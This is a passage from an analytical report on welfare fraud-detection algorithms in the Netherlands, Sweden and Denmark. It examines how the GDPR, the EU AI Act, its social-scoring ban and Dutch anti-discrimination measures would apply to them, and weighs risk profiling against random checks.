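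Under this standard, Trelleborg's source code would not count as an explanation, and the screenshots and flow chart the municipality gave Simon Vinge probably wouldn't either. It might be enough to tell an applicant that the software refused the application because a tax record showed a wage of 9,000 kronor, and would have approved it if the wage had been below 6,000. Only the applicant can demand such an explanation, so Vinge still could not have used the ruling on behalf of the public.

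The right would have helped Charlotta Kronblad less than one might expect, because it applies only if there was an automated decision. Gothenburg denied making one, and the court told Kronblad to prove that it had.

### What the AI Act requires of benefit agencies

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, AI systems are "high-risk" if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The Act does not expressly mention choosing whom to investigate. But its preamble refers to whether recipients are legitimately entitled to a benefit, which is what a fraud model estimates, so the models in all three countries would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

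The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Swedish agency and the Dutch benefits office would have been both. Providers must identify risks to fundamental rights, test the system and examine its training data for bias. A proper examination should have raised doubts about the Danish model Fictitious Employment, which was trained on very few fraud cases. Such an examination might not have stopped the Swedish model, because the Act does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and the agency could have relied on its own lenient test for equal treatment.

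A high-risk system must also let the people overseeing it interpret and override its results. Dutch officials could not see why the model had selected a parent, which would be hard to defend under this rule. But experiments on human review suggest that people often follow a discriminatory recommendation as readily as a fair one, so oversight alone would probably not have revealed the effect of the nationality indicator.

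Deployers must tell people that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can also ask what part the system played. These rules would improve on Copenhagen's letters about a "registry comparison". The right to ask might still not cover a person whom a model flagged and an official cleared, since there may be no adverse decision to explain.

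Public bodies must register their high-risk systems in an EU database. In Denmark, registration could settle whether the authority uses six AI tools or closer to 60. In Sweden, it would have added little, because the inspectorate had already described the model publicly in 2018. Outsiders lacked error rates for later years.

### Assessing the effect on rights

A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong.

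*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for such assessments that appeared in May 2026 in a note for the European Commission's research department. The method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair. It does not combine the ratings into one number, so a good result for privacy cannot cancel out a bad one for equal treatment.

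This would be a sensible way to assess the Swedish model, but no benefit agency has to use it. The note is advice for researchers seeking EU funds and states that it is not official EU guidance. The Commission's AI Office is separately responsible for the official questionnaire.

Agencies may also copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the new one. This saves work, but in Denmark it could have carried over the errors in Udbetaling Danmark's data protection assessment. The quality of the new assessments will also depend on what officials think discrimination is, and *Governing the automated welfare state* (Blom Lussi, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) found that Swedish authorities differed on this.

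### Why the duties start so late

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

The new date covers the Act's sections on classification, risk management, oversight and rights assessments. Registration and the right to an explanation are in other parts of the Act and arguably already apply, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until December 2027.

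Systems already in use have more time to comply. The Act covers them only if their design changes significantly, although the original Act required public authorities to make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A Danish model from 2016 could therefore run for 14 years before the main duties applied to it. Even then, each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

One change could help sooner. According to the regulation's preamble, agencies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Several Swedish agencies had been unsure whether they could do this. But the provision does not require bias checks by agencies that merely use a system, so they can still avoid finding out whether it is biased.

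### Whether Trelleborg's software is AI

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems based only on rules that people have defined for carrying out operations automatically. Trelleborg's software compared applications with rules of this kind, so it almost certainly falls outside the definition. The strongest argument for including it is that the Act covers some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, and the software had 136,000 lines of rules. But checking whether an income exceeds a limit is ordinary calculation, regardless of how many limits the software checks.

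The AI Act's exclusion of rules written by people leaves a serious gap, because those rules can discriminate too. Staff at DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, designed a profile to choose which students to check, using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. The profile selected students with a migration background more often. An agency could replace a learned model with a similar hand-written profile and avoid the AI Act's duties, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR and discrimination law.

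The Act also does not cover the costliest Dutch failure, the all-or-nothing rule, because the rule came from how officials and judges read a statute. Even a perfect audit of the risk model would have left it in place. The remedy came when the Council of State changed its position in October 2019 and a hardship clause followed in 2020.

### Does the ban on social scoring cover fraud models?

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, with no extra time for older systems. The social scoring ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment. It applies only when that treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

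Amnesty International argues that the Danish models meet this definition, which Udbetaling Danmark denies. The models evaluate people by personal characteristics. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, being singled out for extra fraud checks also counts as unfavourable treatment, which contradicts the Swedish agency's claim that selection puts nobody at a disadvantage.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the data are relevant. As an example of a prohibited practice, the guidelines describe an agency that estimates the risk of benefit fraud from a spouse's nationality, use of social media or other facts with no apparent connection to fraud. They allow checks based on lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. The Danish model Really Single seems to be permitted, because it uses the size of a home, which has some bearing on whether a person lives alone.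 Model Abroad is less clear because it uses citizenship, although the authority can argue that ties to another country are relevant to whether someone has moved there.

Amnesty International's reading of the social scoring ban seems too broad for the Danish models as a whole. If linking registers to detect fraud always counted as social scoring, the ban would cover much of the ordinary benefit control that the guidelines expressly allow. But outsiders can't check whether an agency's inputs are relevant if the agency keeps them secret.

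### The Dutch register and the discrimination test

The Netherlands has its own public register of government algorithms, but registration is largely voluntary. On 26 March 2026 the register listed 1,392 algorithms, of which authorities had classified only 38 as high-risk, according to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026). Many municipalities had registered nothing. Others had listed software for sorting email or anonymising documents, entries that are of little use to a benefit claimant.

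Authorities classify their own systems, and a high-risk label brings more duties. The report suggests in one passage that the number is low because officials don't understand the definition, and in another that they misclassify systems to avoid the rules. The figures fit both explanations. Either way, a register of this kind would have exposed the benefits office's model only if the office had chosen to enter it and describe it honestly. The Tax Administration's misleading answers to the regulator make that doubtful.

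The discrimination test is also voluntary. Over four group sessions, staff look for places where their own procedures might treat people unfairly because of their background. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reports that about 40 public bodies used it in six months. Parliament wanted to make it compulsory for all public service providers. The home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused, saying the test was too new, compulsion could weaken it and some organisations had similar tools. The ministry will instead spend more than €4.3 million promoting it between 2026 and 2030.

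Heerma's second reason has some merit, since officials forced to attend may just fill in the forms. But the bodies that most need the test may be the least likely to volunteer. Staff at the Dutch benefits office believed that a shared nationality could be a sign of organised fraud. Four sessions might have led someone to question this belief, or the group might have endorsed it as good investigative practice.

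Another gap is that Dutch equal-treatment law generally does not cover decisions that the state imposes on people, except for racial discrimination in social security. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could therefore hear complaints from parents in the childcare scandal, but ECRI (2026), the Council of Europe's anti-racism body, reports that the institute had to set aside more than 800 other complaints in 2022. The government is preparing to extend the law, and Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme juni 2026* (2026) says a draft should be ready for consultation in the first half of 2027.

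Existing discrimination law can stop a model if someone inspects it, but enforcement can take years. The Dutch probation service used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The service received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures. In February 2026 an inspectorate found software errors, outdated data and unlawful indirect discrimination, and the service stopped using the program immediately.

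### The call to stop profiling

On 7 May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), an advisory body created partly in response to the childcare scandal, went much further than these measures. It called on the government to end its current and planned data-driven profiling and check people at random, or check everyone, instead. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes this as a temporary halt. The commission's report sets no end date, but it allows profiling to return under strict conditions.

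One of its reasons is that models learn from earlier checks. If inspectors concentrate on one neighbourhood, they find more violations there, and a model trained on the results will send them back. Profiling can also unintentionally target poor people. The Dutch Tax Administration regarded people who received the highest benefits as the most likely to commit fraud, and under the benefit rules these people had the lowest incomes.

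The commission also worries that several agencies may select the same people. Suppose three agencies each check 10% of one group and 5% of everyone else, independently of one another. Each agency sees a gap of five percentage points. But the chance of at least one check is 27% for that group and 14% for everyone else, a gap of 13 points. Neither the AI Act nor the Dutch assessment methods would reliably reveal this larger gap, because each authority examines its own system. The commission therefore wants one central supervisor to review profiling algorithms before use and consider their combined effect.

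The commission says that if the government keeps profiling, it must show that each use is necessary and proportionate, publish its reasons, test for direct and indirect discrimination beforehand, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use. These conditions would have caught more failures than the AI Act would. The benefits office could hardly have shown that it needed its nationality indicator, which it eventually dropped as no longer useful.

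The government has not said whether it agrees. In the July letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties said it would respond when it replies to the commission's final report of 8 June, but could not yet say when that would be. In the meantime, the MP Beckerman tabled a motion asking the government to carry out the recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). DUO is already building a new selection system, which will undergo an independent audit before use, according to *Commission*, an article in the Dutch university newspaper Delta.

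### The case for keeping risk selection

The best argument for risk selection is that random checks also burden innocent people, and often more of them. The two invented groups used earlier to explain false positives show this. Each has 10,000 applicants, and 20% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B have made a mistake. The model flags 400 people in A and 200 in B, and half of the people it flags have made a mistake.

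| Method | Mistakes found | Honest people checked in A | Honest people checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 600 checks | 300 | 200 (2.5%) | 100 (1.1%) |
| Random, 600 checks | 90 | 240 (3%) | 270 (3%) |
| Random, 2,000 checks | 300 | 800 (10%) | 900 (10%) |

Under the model, honest people in group A are more likely to be checked than honest people in group B, but less likely than they would be under random selection. Someone who cares about the burden on group A, and not only about equality between the groups, has a reason to prefer the model to random selection.

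The argument depends on the model being accurate. If fewer than 40% of its flags in group A were correct, honest people in that group would be better off with 600 random checks. An agency that doesn't know what share of its model's flags are correct in each group can't use this argument. The argument also doesn't justify the Swedish model's treatment of women.

Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee on profiling, told the University of Amsterdam that, according to research, random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. This is true in some circumstances. The commission cites William Press, an American scientist who studied the search for a rare offender such as a terrorist. In a group of 100 people with one offender, ten might each have a 5% chance of being guilty, while the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally. If inspectors keep no record of whom they have cleared,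 they need 100 checks on average when they choose at random. They need just as many when they check people in proportion to their risk, because they keep returning to the same innocent suspects. Milder profiling, in proportion to the square root of the risk, would take 80.

Benefit agencies face a different problem. About a fifth of the Swedish applications sampled for 2021 contained a mistake, and an agency can record whom it has already cleared, so a reasonably accurate model should find more mistakes per check than random selection would. But people outside the profiled groups may comply less if they expect never to be checked, and random checks keep them uncertain.

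Agencies also have to consider what would replace a model. Dutch officials searched for all Ghanaian benefit applicants without an algorithm, and Danish investigators act on tips from neighbours. If an agency dropped its model and relied more on hunches and tips, discrimination could continue and leave even less evidence. The commission proposes random or complete checks instead, but Danish law requires the control team to take cases that others report, so tips would probably still partly replace the model.

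Checking everyone works well when a reliable record directly shows whether a claim is correct. The Swedish agency now expects employers' data on absences to do this. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of using the wrong record.

The commission and the agencies could both accept a model that an agency has tested against a random sample, with error rates published for each group. They disagree about whether models should run before that evidence exists. The commission would stop them until agencies prove them fair, while the agencies have generally kept theirs running until someone else proved otherwise. The commission's position is more persuasive for systems that have run for years without a published test, because only the agencies could have produced the evidence.

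### The rules against the cases

The table shows what each rule might have caught if it had applied at the time. It includes the two voluntary Dutch measures only for the Dutch case.

| Rule | Applies from | Dutch childcare benefit | Swedish parental allowance model | Danish fraud models | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in SCHUFA | 2018; ruling in 2023 | Perhaps the model's selections | Perhaps the control investigations | Perhaps the choice of whom to investigate | Yes, the missing legal authority |
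| Right to an explanation, as read in Dun & Bradstreet Austria | 2018; ruling in 2025 | Perhaps, for parents who knew to ask | Perhaps, but not unequal error rates | Perhaps, if the law allows no exception | Yes, for applicants |
| AI Act: bias checks and human oversight | December 2027; later for older systems | Yes, officials who could not see the reasons for a selection | Uncertain, as there is no limit on group differences | Probably the weak training data | No, almost certainly not AI |
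| AI Act: registration and rights assessment | December 2027 for assessments; registration date unclear | Perhaps the nationality indicator | Little that was not already public | The number and purpose of the models | No |
| AI Act: ban on social scoring | February 2025 | Uncertain | Uncertain, as the inputs are secret | Disputed | No |
| Dutch algorithm register | Voluntary | Only if the office had registered the model | – | – | – |
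| Dutch discrimination test | Voluntary | Only if staff had questioned their own methods | – | – | – |
| Proportionality in Dutch repayment cases | October 2019 | Yes, the all-or-nothing rule | – | – | – |
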